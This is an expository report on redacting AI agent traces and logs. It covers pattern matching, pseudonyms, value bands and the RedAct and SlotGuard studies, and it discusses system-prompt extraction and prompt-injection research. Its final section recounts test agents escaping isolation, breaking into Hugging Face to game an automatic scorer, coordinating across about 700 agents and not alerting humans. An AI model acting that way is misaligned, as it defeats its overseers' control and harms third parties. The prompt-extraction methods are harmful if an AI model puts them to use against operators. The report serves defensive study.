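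Sentry's *Data Privacy* describes collecting the text of prompts and responses as the current default. Before version 3.0 of its Python library, Sentry treated this text as personal data and left it out unless the operator opted in. An operator who relied on the old default could start sending system prompts to Sentry after an upgrade.

LangChain's *Prevent logging of sensitive data in traces* explains that hiding inputs and outputs in LangSmith, the company's tracing product, does not hide the metadata, which the operator has to hide separately. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* is built for OpenTelemetry but records text by default, so an operator can't assume that every compatible library has the same default.

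### Patterns and entity detectors

The simplest redaction tools use regular expressions, which describe the shape of a piece of text. Small differences in a pattern change what gets redacted. pkg.go.dev's *redactionprocessor* (2026) documents a filter for OpenTelemetry's collector and includes an example pattern for Visa card numbers. The pattern doesn't allow spaces, so it would miss a number typed as 4111 1111 1111 1111. An example from Langfuse allows spaces and hyphens but accepts any sequence of 13 to 19 digits, so it would also mask a 13-digit timestamp. The collector's filter checks only text values by default, so it would miss a card number stored as an integer.

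Patterns also miss information in an unexpected form or place. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, used five patterns to redact the trace of a workflow that had returned the wrong customer's records. The patterns removed identifiers from the request and the records but left a copy of the customer's email address in a notification, encoded in a way that a simple program could decode. A LangChain masking tool searches only ten levels into nested data by default, so it leaves anything deeper unchanged.

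Entity detectors such as Presidio, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft, add a language model that recognises names and places from context. They can find names that follow no fixed pattern, but they can also mistake a teapot called "Charlotte" for a person, and they may miss a company's own account numbers. Xu and colleagues found that Presidio's default settings left in identifiers that could reveal the customer. LangChain warns that its own examples using patterns and Presidio are incomplete, and advises operators to test any such tool before using it in production.

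### Why detectors pass a system prompt

The instruction "Approve refunds up to $50 and pass larger ones to a person" contains no name, address or card number for a detector of personal data to remove. Sentry checks system instructions, but its default scrubbers would leave this rule in place because they replace only email addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens, a type of access credential.

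The automatic filter in Pan's account let the system prompt through because the prompt looked like ordinary text. A more capable detector would have the same problem, because whether a sentence is confidential depends on where it came from. The shop's public help page might say that staff review refunds above a certain amount, and a detector that removed every such sentence would remove harmless text too. The operator therefore has to label the field as confidential when creating it, and every later program has to treat it as confidential.

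Pan recommends an automatic check that rejects new code if it adds a prompt field without a label. The tracing system should also withhold any unlabelled field, so that a forgotten label doesn't cause a leak.

A label on the system-instructions field doesn't protect copies of its contents in other fields. The input messages can also contain the system prompt, and a reply to a customer might mention the $50 limit, which would put the rule in the output messages. The shop has to label every field where the rule could appear, including tool descriptions. It can then search a sample export for sentences from its prompt, although this would miss paraphrases.

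### Keeping only permitted fields

An operator can list the fields to remove, but a new field will get through until someone adds it to the list. An allowlist avoids this by naming the fields to keep and removing the rest. According to pkg.go.dev, the collector's redaction filter removes every attribute (a named field on a record) if its allowlist is empty. The list is empty by default in Grafana Labs' version of the collector, so an operator who forgets to configure the filter loses data but doesn't expose it.

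Allowlists have several weaknesses:

- A permitted field can contain confidential text. If the shop permits a field called `notes`, staff might paste part of the system prompt into it. The filter can check permitted fields for known patterns, but a prompt has no pattern to check for.
- The filter can add a list of the fields it removed. A removed field called `manual_review_threshold` would tell a reader that a threshold exists. The filter's documentation warns that this list can leak information and offers a silent setting that omits it.
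- A span's name isn't an attribute. OpenTelemetry recommends names such as `execute_tool issue_refund`, so the tool's name remains even if the filter removes the tool-name field. The masking function that Langfuse recommends can't change span names either. The shop needs a neutral name from the start or a separate rule to rewrite it.

Some fields are useful only for telling one version from another. The engineers in Pan's account could have logged an identifier such as `prompt-k7q2` instead of the whole system prompt and kept the text in a restricted store. The same works for tool schemas.

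The identifier for each version of the prompt should be random. A sequence number would show how often the shop changes its rules, and a plain hash of the prompt would let an outsider check guesses. Someone with an old copy of the prompt could try different refund limits until the hash matched, provided nothing else had changed. Even a random identifier shows when the prompt changed, so a reader can compare the agent's behaviour before and after. The shop also needs to keep every old version so that engineers can look up the text for each identifier.

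### Pseudonyms

An engineer investigating the double refund needs to know whether both payment requests were for the same order, but doesn't need the order number. Replacing the number with a pseudonym, a token that stays the same within a stated scope, lets the engineer compare the two requests.

A hash function such as SHA-256 can create the token. It turns an order number into a long string of characters, always gives the same result for the same input, and is usually impractical to reverse. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* shows how to replace a user's identifier with a hash, but warns that people can reverse the hash if there are few possible identifiers.

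An outsider can recover a hashed order number by trying every possible value. A six-digit order number has only a million possible values, so the outsider can hash each one and find the result that matches the token in the log. At a million hashes per second, a modest speed for an ordinary computer, this takes one second. A longer hash hardly helps, because there are still only a million order numbers to try. IPv4 addresses, the older type of internet address, have about 4.3 billion possible values, which would take 72 minutes to try at the same speed.

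A keyed hash prevents this search by adding a secret:

token = HMAC(key, identifier)

With HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), the outsider can still list every order number but can't calculate the tokens without the key. pkg.go.dev recommends HMAC for data such as internet addresses and requires a key of at least 32 bytes for HMAC-SHA256, which is far too long to guess. Anyone who steals the key can repeat the one-second search, so the shop has to keep the key away from everyone who receives the tokens.

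The shop also has to choose how widely each key applies.

| | One key for all runs | One key per run |
|---|---|---|
| The same order twice in one run | Same token | Same token |
| The same order in two runs | Same token | Different tokens |
| What an engineer can check | Refunds on one order across different conversations | Whether both requests in one run were for the same order |
| What an outsider can link | A customer's or order's entire history | Events in one run, plus any runs linked by other clues |
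| Effect of a stolen key | Exposes the order numbers in every run | Exposes the order numbers in one run |

One key per run is enough to investigate the teapot refund, but it would hide the split claim for the serving dishes. If each of the four claims is in a separate run, the log shows a different order token for each. With one key for all runs, both an investigator and an outsider would see four refunds on the same order.

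To avoid storing thousands of separate keys, the shop can calculate each run's key from a master key and the run's identifier, again using HMAC. However, a thief with the master key could then recreate all the others. Even with a different key for each run, Xu and colleagues could still link some traces because other information in them was similar.

Tokens match only if the inputs match exactly. If one tool writes `482913` and another writes `#482913`, the same order gets two tokens, and an engineer might conclude that the agent paid the wrong order. The shop has to convert identifiers to a standard form before replacing them with tokens, and find encoded copies of them in messages and tool results.

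### Bands for amounts

OpenTelemetry suggests making a value less precise instead of hashing it, for example by keeping only the month and year of a date or the domain of an email address. The shop can likewise record a range for each refund instead of the exact amount. The ranges' endpoints determine how well they hide the limit.

| Amount shown in the log | What the agent did | Where the limit could be |
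|---|---|---|
| Over $25, up to $50 | Paid every claim | At or near the top of the band, or higher |
| Over $50, up to $75 | Sent every claim to staff | At or near the bottom of the band, or lower |
| Over $40, up to $80 | Paid some claims and sent others to staff | Inside the band |

With bands of $25, the agent's behaviour changes exactly at a band edge, which reveals the $50 limit. A few claims would leave some doubt about the exact figure, but 100 claims in the $25 to $50 band would leave little. If the limit were $49 and claims were equally likely to be any amount in that band, 4% of them would go to staff. The probability that none of the 100 would go to staff is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%.

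The mixed results in the $40 to $80 band show only that the limit is somewhere inside it. However, a reader with many runs can count the results. Suppose that claims are equally likely to be any amount in the band, and that the agent paid 25 of 100. The limit is then probably about a quarter of the way up:

Estimated limit = $40 + 0.25 × $40 = $50

With samples of this size, about 95% of estimates would be within $3.40 of the true limit. The shop could reduce this risk by withholding either the amount band or the agent's decision from anyone who receives many runs.

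The shop should also keep the same bands. If it later switched to a band of $30 to $60 and the results in that band were also mixed, a reader could combine the two bands and place the limit between $40 and $60. Bands don't hide amounts from the customers who submitted the claims.

### The refund trace before and after

Suppose the shop sends the teapot trace to a contractor who maintains the payment service. The contractor needs to see the timeout, the sequence of events and whether both payment requests were for the same order. The shop can redact the rest. The order number and tokens below are invented, and real HMAC tokens are longer.

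| Field | Before | After | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent name | `refund-agent` | Removed | Allowlist |
| Model requested and model that responded | The model's name | Removed | Allowlist |
| Conversation identifier | The original identifier | `conv-51d9` | Keyed pseudonym, one key per run |
| System instructions | "Approve refunds up to $50 and pass larger ones to a person" | `prompt-k7q2` | Random version identifier |
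| Tool definitions | The names and arguments of all three tools | `tools-m4x9` | Random version identifier |
| Tool descriptions | What each tool is for | Removed | Allowlist |
| Input and output messages | The complaint, the tool results and the agent's replies | Removed | Not recorded |
| Names of the two payment spans | `execute_tool issue_refund` | `execute_tool payment` | Rewriting rule |
| Order number in the tool arguments | `482913` | `order-8f3a` | Keyed pseudonym, one key per run |
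| Refund amount | $38 | Up to $40 | Value band |
| Customer's email address | The full address | Removed | Allowlist |
| Token counts | 910 in and 31 out on the first model call, and so on | Removed | Allowlist |
| Duration of the failed payment request | 5.0 s | 4 to 8 s | Value band |
| Error type | `timeout` | `timeout` | Kept |
| Order of the steps | Lookup, payment, payment, email | Unchanged | Kept |

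The contractor can see that a payment request timed out after 4 to 8 seconds and that the agent then made another request for `order-8f3a`, which succeeded. This is enough to start looking for a double refund. The contractor can't confirm from the bands that both requests were for the same amount, but the shop could record whether the amounts matched without showing either one.

The redacted trace no longer contains the $50 rule, the customer's name or the text of the complaint. It still shows that the agent repeats a payment request after a timeout, which an outsider could try to exploit. Removing the error or the second request would hide this, but would also remove what the contractor needs. The shop could instead have the harness attach the same reference number to both requests and have the payment service pay each reference only once. It could then leave the retry in the log with much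 less risk.

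## Measured effects of redaction

The contractor in the refund example could still investigate a double payment using a redacted trace, but one example can't show how often redaction removes evidence that a reader needs, or how much information it leaves for an outsider. Three studies from 2026 measured both. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Chang Xu and colleagues tried to protect customers' identities. In *RedAct*, Shuwen Xu and colleagues tried to protect an operator's procedures. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park tried to protect the file paths and credentials that an agent sends to its model provider.

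### The wrong customer's records

Chang Xu and colleagues built three data-processing workflows with invented customers, then introduced faults. In one case, a workflow should have returned customer A's 64 records but returned 16 of customer B's because a filter selected the wrong customer. To fix this, an engineer needs to know that the request and the records belong to different customers, but not who the customers are.

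A repair program read a redacted copy of the trace and could change up to two settings at one stage of the workflow. Other software then applied the change, reran the workflow and checked the output, so a correct diagnosis followed by the wrong fix didn't count as a success.

Pattern matching replaced both customers' identifiers with placeholders. The repair program couldn't tell whether the placeholders stood for the same customer, so it changed nothing. Two other methods preserved the comparison:

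- A comparison fact is a result that the operator's software works out from the original data before removing that data. In this case, it said that none of the records belonged to the requested customer.
- Pseudonyms gave the request and the records different tokens, so the repair program could see for itself that they didn't match.

With either method, the repair program never received A's identity and set the filter to "requested". The workflow then looked up the requested customer in the original request and returned A's 64 records.

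Chang Xu and colleagues tested privacy with a program that scored how well each trace matched each customer on a list of 32. The program could decode disguised email addresses and recognise parts of identifiers. A trace counted as uniquely identifying the requested customer if that customer alone had the highest score.

### Repairs and identifications

The main test had 240 runs, of which 210 contained a fault. In 20 of the faulty runs the output was correct anyway, so a program that changed nothing would score 20 out of 210.

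| Version of the trace | Faults repaired or harmless (of 210) | Customers uniquely identified (of 240) | Customers directly exposed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern matching | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Presidio, default settings | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms, one key per run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

The unredacted traces exposed the requested customer in every run but uniquely identified that customer in only 65 runs, because they also contained other customers' details and several customers often tied for the highest score. Pattern matching removed the competing matches but often left a disguised copy of the requested customer's details, which broke the tie. The last column ignores ties and counts strong matches, such as a complete email address. The count for pattern matching is lower there because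 part of an identifier can single someone out without exposing all of it.

The result also depends on the attacker's skill. A simpler matching program, which didn't standardise the text or look for partial identifiers, uniquely identified only 49 customers after pattern matching. An operator who tested its redaction with that program would have missed most of the problem.

With metadata only, the repair program detected 115 of the 120 faults in the structure of a workflow, such as an incomplete scan of the data. In another 60 faults, a workflow returned the wrong customer's records or mixed in another customer's. The program detected all 60 with comparison facts and none with metadata only or pattern matching.

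Removing names can also hide which agent caused a failure. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of finding the responsible agent in a transcript of several agents working together. The most accurate method was right 54.3% of the time with the full transcript and 4.2% with the agents' names removed. The accuracy of the other two fell to zero. A hidden statistical signal in each agent's choice of words raised the best accuracy without names to 24.5%. Pseudonyms might preserve more accuracy, but Nian and colleagues didn't test them.

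### A second repair program

The repair program's perfect score with comparison facts may be inflated, because the facts and the program use the same set of comparisons. Chang Xu and colleagues therefore tested a separately written program on 42 other faulty runs. It produced the correct output in all 42 with unredacted traces or pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts and 28 with pattern matching. The researchers had decided beforehand that a good method should lose no more than two repairs, so comparison facts, which lost three, did not meet the standard.

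Two of the three lost repairs involved a delimiter, the character that separates fields in a data file. The facts included the resulting error but not the delimiter setting, so the program couldn't find the cause.

In the third case, the filter had selected the wrong customer's transactions. The facts showed that two stages had the same number of transactions but different totals, which the program wrongly took as evidence that the workflow had altered the amounts. This left two equally good repairs, and the program chose neither. With pseudonyms, the program could detect that the two stages contained different transactions.

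An operator that uses comparison facts has to predict which comparisons a reader will need. Pseudonyms let the reader choose more of the comparisons, but they also give an outsider more to compare.

It is less clear whether comparison facts help when the reader is a model. In a smaller test on traces from a language-model agent, a model-based classifier named the fault correctly in 30 of 144 runs with comparison facts and 26 with metadata only, a difference that could easily be chance. The classifier read at most 768 tokens of each trace, so a stronger model that read more might do better.

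### Row counts and linked traces

Chang Xu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell that two traces involved the same customer and input data. They measured AUC, the probability that the attacker rates a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching pair (50% if the attacker guesses at random).

In one workflow, the AUC was 96.3% for pseudonyms with one key per run and 65.9% for comparison facts. The two methods tied in the other two workflows, at 87.5% in one and 50% in the other. Pseudonyms with one key for all runs reached 100% in all three workflows, as expected, because their tokens match across runs.

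Numbers can identify a customer even if the log contains no names or tokens. If an attacker knows that customer A is the only one on the list with exactly 64 records, a trace showing that the filter selected 64 rows points to A. This row-count attack identified the requested customer in 97 of 240 runs under each of the 15 export policies in the study, including the metadata-only policy.

Removing seven fields from the comparison-fact version, including counts of rows, bytes and keys, stopped the attack completely. The original repair program still scored 210 out of 210. Chang Xu and colleagues didn't test the second repair program or the linking attack on this version, and they didn't remove the counts from the version with pseudonyms.

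The zeros in the table are also limited evidence, because the researchers wrote the pseudonym rules for the same identifier formats that the matching program searched for. A real log might contain a format that nobody anticipated, and a stronger attacker might combine other clues.

None of these methods is meant to hide how the workflow operates, because the repair program needs information about settings and processing steps to fix a fault.

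### Rewriting a trace to hide a procedure

RedAct rewrites traces so that another model can't learn an agent's private methods from them. The owner of the agent's skills runs it in four steps:

1. A language model reads the task and the private skill files, then lists the items to protect, such as formulas, thresholds, tool choices and validation routines.
2. A person merges duplicate items in the list.
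3. A language model rewrites the agent's turns in general terms. It keeps the order of the steps, evidence of which tools the agent used and the final answer.
4. A program rejects the new trace if its format is invalid, its turns don't line up with the originals or the final answer has changed.

In the lake-warming example, the original trace contains the start of a script that performs factor analysis, a statistical method for finding common patterns in several variables. The rewritten trace records only that the agent created an analysis script. RedAct rewrites the agent's turns, but a later tool result still contains a table labelled as a loadings matrix, which a statistician would recognise as the output of factor analysis.

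Shuwen Xu and colleagues used CapTraceBench to measure how much the rewritten traces helped six other models. The table gives the average share of step-by-step checks that the models passed.

| What the model had | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 68.0% | 51.3% |
| Skills extracted from unedited traces | 73.5% | 57.8% |
| Skills extracted from protected traces | 67.5% | 56.1% |
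| Skills evolved from unedited traces | 73.7% | 61.8% |
| Skills evolved from protected traces | 66.3% | 49.9% |
| Retrieval of unedited traces | 71.8% | 58.1% |
| Retrieval of protected traces | 65.5% | 49.4% |

Across all tasks, the models did slightly worse with skills from protected traces than with no skills. A vague procedure may have distracted them from better methods of their own, although the study doesn't test this explanation.

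Redaction was less effective on hard tasks, where private methods are most valuable, than the overall average indicates. Skills extracted from unedited traces raised the hard-task score by 6.5 points, and those from protected traces raised it by 4.8, about three-quarters as much. The overall average was lower because the skills from protected traces reduced scores on easy and medium tasks. Models with these skills fully completed 46.1% of all tasks, compared with 45.2% without skills.

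Redaction worked much better when the rewriter had a list of items to protect. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, skills extracted after a generic rewrite without the list still provided 51.6% of the original skills' benefit. With the list, the extracted skills reduced the model's score. An operator therefore has to know which parts of its procedure are secret before it can remove them reliably. Even with the list, 29.4% of the protected items remained in the traces.

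### What an auditor can still see

RedAct kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of the audit evidence that Shuwen Xu and colleagues counted, which included final answers, tool names and required output fields. These percentages measure how much of the evidence remained, not whether someone could use it to diagnose a fault. Chang Xu and colleagues tested whether a reader of redacted traces could make a repair, but Shuwen Xu and colleagues did not.

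Two people rated 50 protected traces for usefulness in an audit, giving an average of 6.48 out of 10. On the study's scale, 5 to 6 means a reader can roughly tell what the agent did but can't locate specific errors, and 7 to 8 means the main workflow is clear but some details are missing. The raters didn't score the original traces, so the study doesn't show how much usefulness the rewriting removed.

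Under its instructions, the rewriter must not use labels such as "REDACTED" and must produce text that resembles a normal agent's log. This avoids drawing an outsider's attention to the secrets, but an auditor also can't tell from the trace which steps are original.

For the refund shop, RedAct might change the agent's explanation that a claim is "below the $50 limit" to say that the claim met the refund policy. It would still keep each claim's outcome, so an outsider who also had the claim amounts could infer the limit.

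### Behavioural watermarks

RedAct can also add a behavioural watermark, a harmless habit that the owner can later look for in other models. The method follows *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026). In some of the released traces, the owner adds an unusual phrase to the user's request and inserts an extra action, such as checking that a new file exists. A model trained on those traces learns to take the action when the phrase appears. The owner can then give a suspected copy several tasks, with and without the phrase, and compare how often it takes the action.

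Meng and colleagues calculate how many queries this test needs. Let q₀ be the rate of the action without the phrase and q₁ the rate with it:

n ≥ (a√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + b√(q₁(1 − q₁)))² / (q₁ − q₀)²

The constants a and b depend on the error rates the owner will accept. For a 1% chance of wrongly identifying a model as a copy and a 5% chance of missing a copy, a is about 2.33 and b is about 1.645. The owner then needs 38 queries if the phrase raises the rate from 5% to 25%, and about 400 if it raises the rate only to 10%.

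Shuwen Xu and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on watermarked traces and ran each one 500 times per watermark, using the matching phrase.

| Watermark | Runs of the trained models that showed it | False alarms in the original models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed markers at the start and end of a task | 99.8% to 100% | 0% |
| A check of the computer's software at the start | 93.6% to 96.4% | 1.3% to 1.9% |
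| An unusual exclamation after an error | 28.3% to 32.2% | 0% |
| A statement of verification after a tool result | 16.4% to 18.5% | 0% |

A watermark that rarely appears can still be useful over many runs. At a rate of 16.4% per run, it has about a 97% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent runs.

These results apply only to models trained on the traces. Shuwen Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the watermark shows up when someone extracts a written skill from the traces or retrieves them as examples. An outsider who studies a trace to write a prompt injection doesn't train a model, so the owner has no copied model to test for the watermark.

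The watermarks also add events that never happened. The software check consists of a command that the agent didn't run and an invented result. Another watermark inserts a sentence in which the agent claims to have verified something. An operator that gave an auditor such a trace would be providing a partly false record.

### Readers who adapt to the defence

Shuwen Xu and colleagues tested readers who treated the protected traces like any others. They didn't test readers who look for vague passages and try to reconstruct what RedAct removed. They acknowledge in an appendix that someone could weaken the watermarks by deleting the fixed markers, rewording the unusual phrases or training the model further, but they didn't measure the effect.

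When Claude Opus 4.6 could retrieve eight protected traces instead of one, its score on the step-by-step checks rose from 68.6% to 71.9%, almost the same as its score without skills (72.1%). The share of tasks it fully completed rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, which is higher than the 49.8% it completed without skills.

Research gives mixed evidence on whether adaptation weakens a related defence, which alters a model's written reasoning so that a student, a model trained on that text, learns less from it. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a student that adjusted its training to the defence scored 11.92 percentage points higher than an ordinary student against one version of the defence and 7.70 points higher against another. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), however, a paraphrasing program failed to undo a defence that changed the style of the reasoning. Neither study tested RedAct, but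 the first shows why tests with readers who don't adapt can overstate how well a defence works.

Some watermarks survive rewriting better than others. Meng and colleagues report that their detection AUC stayed above 85% after filtering, paraphrasing or summarising the traces. Ji, Wan and colleagues tested watermarks hidden in an agent's choice of actions in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026). After rewriting, a version tied to the exact text was detectable in 5% to 17% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 49% to 66% for a version tied to groups of similar actions.

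An attacker may also want to forge a watermark. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that someone who sees many of an owner's traces could learn the pattern and create a new trace that appears to be the owner's. Shuwen Xu and colleagues advise treating RedAct's watermarks as statistical evidence, not proof of ownership.

### Paths and credentials sent to model providers

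SlotGuard runs between the agent and the model provider. It changes the text that the model reads, so bad redaction can stop the agent from completing its task. For example, if SlotGuard replaced every file path with the word PATH, the model couldn't specify which file to open.

SlotGuard instead keeps the parts of a path that help the model:

| Original path | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` | `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` |

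The model receives enough information to identify the file as a PDF in a legal folder, but not the names of the user, company or employee. SlotGuard replaces each credential with a fake one in the same format. It keeps a private table of the original values on the user's machine and restores them when a tool needs them.

Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions, and SlotGuard leaked none. Replacing the credentials with placeholders that named the type of data, such as an API key, leaked 23.5% of them, all from a group of 200 that the researchers had split into pieces. SlotGuard also caught the pieces because it records which fragments belong to which protected values. In a separate test with 9,229 file paths, it removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive.

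They measured task success on another set of 200 tasks.

| What the model read | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted text | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Text redacted by SlotGuard | 98% | 100% | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| Placeholders naming the data type | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Three of the four models did as well or nearly as well with SlotGuard as with the original text, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 10.5 points. Results were similar in a test based on tasks from a simulated company, but that test checked only whether the model chose the right file, not whether it finished the task.

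All the sensitive data in these tests was artificial, and real data may be harder to find. In a test with 30 file names, SlotGuard's rules found only 40% of the sensitive ones. With a small language model added on the user's machine, SlotGuard found all of them, but about one in six of the names it flagged was harmless, and each check typically took about 0.7 seconds. Xia and Park didn't test whether an attacker could reconstruct the hidden values from the surrounding text.

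An attacker who breaks into a provider to steal working keys, as happened in Dragos's test, would get fake ones in place of any that SlotGuard had recognised. They would still get the agent's instructions. The refund agent's model has to read the $50 rule to follow it, so SlotGuard can't hide that rule from the provider.

### Prompt injection before and after redaction

No published study appears to measure how often prompt injection succeeds before and after an operator redacts its logs. The three studies of redaction measured identification, the reuse of procedures and the leakage of private values. An improvement in any of these doesn't show that an agent has become harder to manipulate.

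The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed what the attacker knew. In the banking test by Alizadeh and colleagues, knowing the user's and the model's names raised the attack success rate by 4.1 percentage points. Redaction could remove that advantage if the log were the attacker's only source for both names. Attackers can also improve their results without a log. In the same study, choosing the best of four standard wordings for each task raised the success rate about 2.5 points above that of the best single wording.

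Tool calls helped VeriGrey more, adding 11.1 points, but it had access to them during its attacks. Redacting old logs wouldn't take that feedback away from an attacker who could still test the agent and see its tool calls.

A direct test would give three groups of attackers the same agent and the same number of attempts. One group would have no log, another a redacted log and the third a full log. The effect of redaction would then be:

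Share of the log's advantage removed = (success with full log − success with redacted log) / (success with full log − success with no log)

For example, if the success rates were 10% with no log, 14% with a redacted log and 30% with a full log, redaction would have removed 16 of the 20 percentage points the full log added, or 80%. If the full log gave no advantage, the formula wouldn't apply and redaction would have nothing to prevent.

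The attackers would need to know how the redaction works and have time to adapt to it. The test should also count attacks that contain no injected instructions, such as splitting a refund claim to stay below the limit.

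## Secrecy, accountability and access to full logs

Redacting logs makes an agent safer only if outsiders could exploit the redacted information and can't easily get it another way. Many security specialists advise operators to assume that outsiders will get it. Redaction also hinders investigators, who need the records when an agent does harm.

### The case against relying on secrecy

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, advises operators in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. In one of its examples, the prompt of a bank's chatbot contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If customers who learn the limit can exceed it, the main fault is that the bank relied on the model to enforce it. OWASP recommends enforcing such limits outside the model, in software that is predictable and auditable. It also expects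 attackers to work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the application.

The advice resembles a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. He argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Neither Kerckhoffs nor OWASP tells operators to publish everything, and OWASP still lists the exposure of internal rules as a risk.

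### Extracting prompts by conversation

Outsiders can sometimes get an agent's system prompt by asking for it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, asked Claude Code for its system prompt, and it disclosed all 6,973 tokens. Its subagents, which are helper agents with their own prompts, refused at first. The researchers then told Claude Code to use an extraction strategy, and it persuaded the subagents to disclose their prompts too. One of these prompts scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to a copy that someone had recovered by taking apart Claude Code's software package.

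Zheng and colleagues also built a program that chooses among 28 conversational approaches and makes up to 20 attempts per model. They report success on all 41 commercial models they tested. However, they counted a model as a success if different attempts produced similar accounts of its prompt, so a model that repeated the same false account would also count. False accounts are a real concern because about 27% of the models named the wrong company as their developer.

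In a separate test with known prompts, an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, while describing the types of attack in the prompt reduced it by 18.4%. Geng and colleagues, however, found that an instruction against disclosure in skills stopped direct prompting completely. The two studies used different attacks on different material, so an operator can't assume that such an instruction will work.

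In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an existing attack on 150 system prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The attack recovered less from longer, more structured prompts, and less when it could see only the final answer. The researchers' own method rebuilds a prompt section by section. On six agents that operate phones, websites and computers, its copies were on average 12.2% more faithful than those from earlier methods.

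Measures of similarity can also mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar. A copy that told the agent to refuse scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a rough paraphrase with the correct meaning scored 27.

Some developers publish their own prompts. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in 2024, and xAI put prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub in 2025. Volunteers also maintain public collections of leaked prompts, and Li and colleagues used three of these as sources. A general chatbot's prompt may contain less sensitive information than one with a shop's refund rules, so these examples don't show that every operator could safely publish its prompt.

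### What secrecy still protects

A trace contains information that a prompt doesn't. The refund agent's prompt includes the $50 limit, but only its trace shows that the agent repeated its payment request after a timeout, a weakness the shop may not have noticed.

Knowledge of a prompt can also help an attacker. Li and colleagues measured this as:

Adversarial utility = attack success rate with the extracted prompt − attack success rate without it

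On agents, their method improved this measure by an average of 30.5% over earlier extraction methods. Because the figure compares extraction methods, it doesn't show how much having a prompt raised the attack success rate.

Concealment makes that knowledge harder to acquire. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 conversational turns to extract an answer from closed commercial models and 1.3 from models modified by the community. Neither is a serious obstacle, but testing the refund agent takes more effort. Finding the limit to within a dollar could take seven claims, and each claim needs an order and leaves a record. Some claims would go to staff, who might notice the pattern. Someone with a leaked log could find the limit without making any claims.

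An example shows how secrecy and enforcement work together. Suppose 100 dishonest customers each have one $100 order. Customers who know the limit take as much as they can without staff approval, splitting their claims if necessary. Customers who don't know it make one claim each. Half ask for $30 and get it, and the other half ask for $80 and have their claims rejected by staff.

| | Limit only in the prompt | Limit per order enforced by the payment service |
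|---|---|---|
| Customers know the limit | $10,000 lost | $5,000 lost |
| Customers don't know the limit | $1,500 lost | $1,500 lost |

Secrecy saves the shop money in both columns, but one customer could end that protection by posting the limit online. The enforced limit would still work after that. If the orders were worth $400 each, customers who knew the limit could take $40,000 under the prompt rule but only $5,000 under the enforced one.

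The enforced limit doesn't fix every weakness that a trace reveals. If the agent refunds $20 twice after a timeout, the payment service would allow it because the $40 total is within the limit. Until the service can recognise repeated requests, the shop has good reason to keep the retry out of logs that outsiders can read.

### What investigators learned from full records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day in August as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

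The agents' messages and reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on those records, concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. They wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer. A record of network connections alone would not have revealed that belief.

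The records also showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

Identifiers helped the two companies connect their investigations. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July but at first had no reason to link it to the break-in Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If each company had shared only pseudonyms made with its own key, they could not have found these matches.

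### The limits of the investigators' access

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, they took a random sample of 100 messages the agents had exchanged and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators initially found the agent responsible for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

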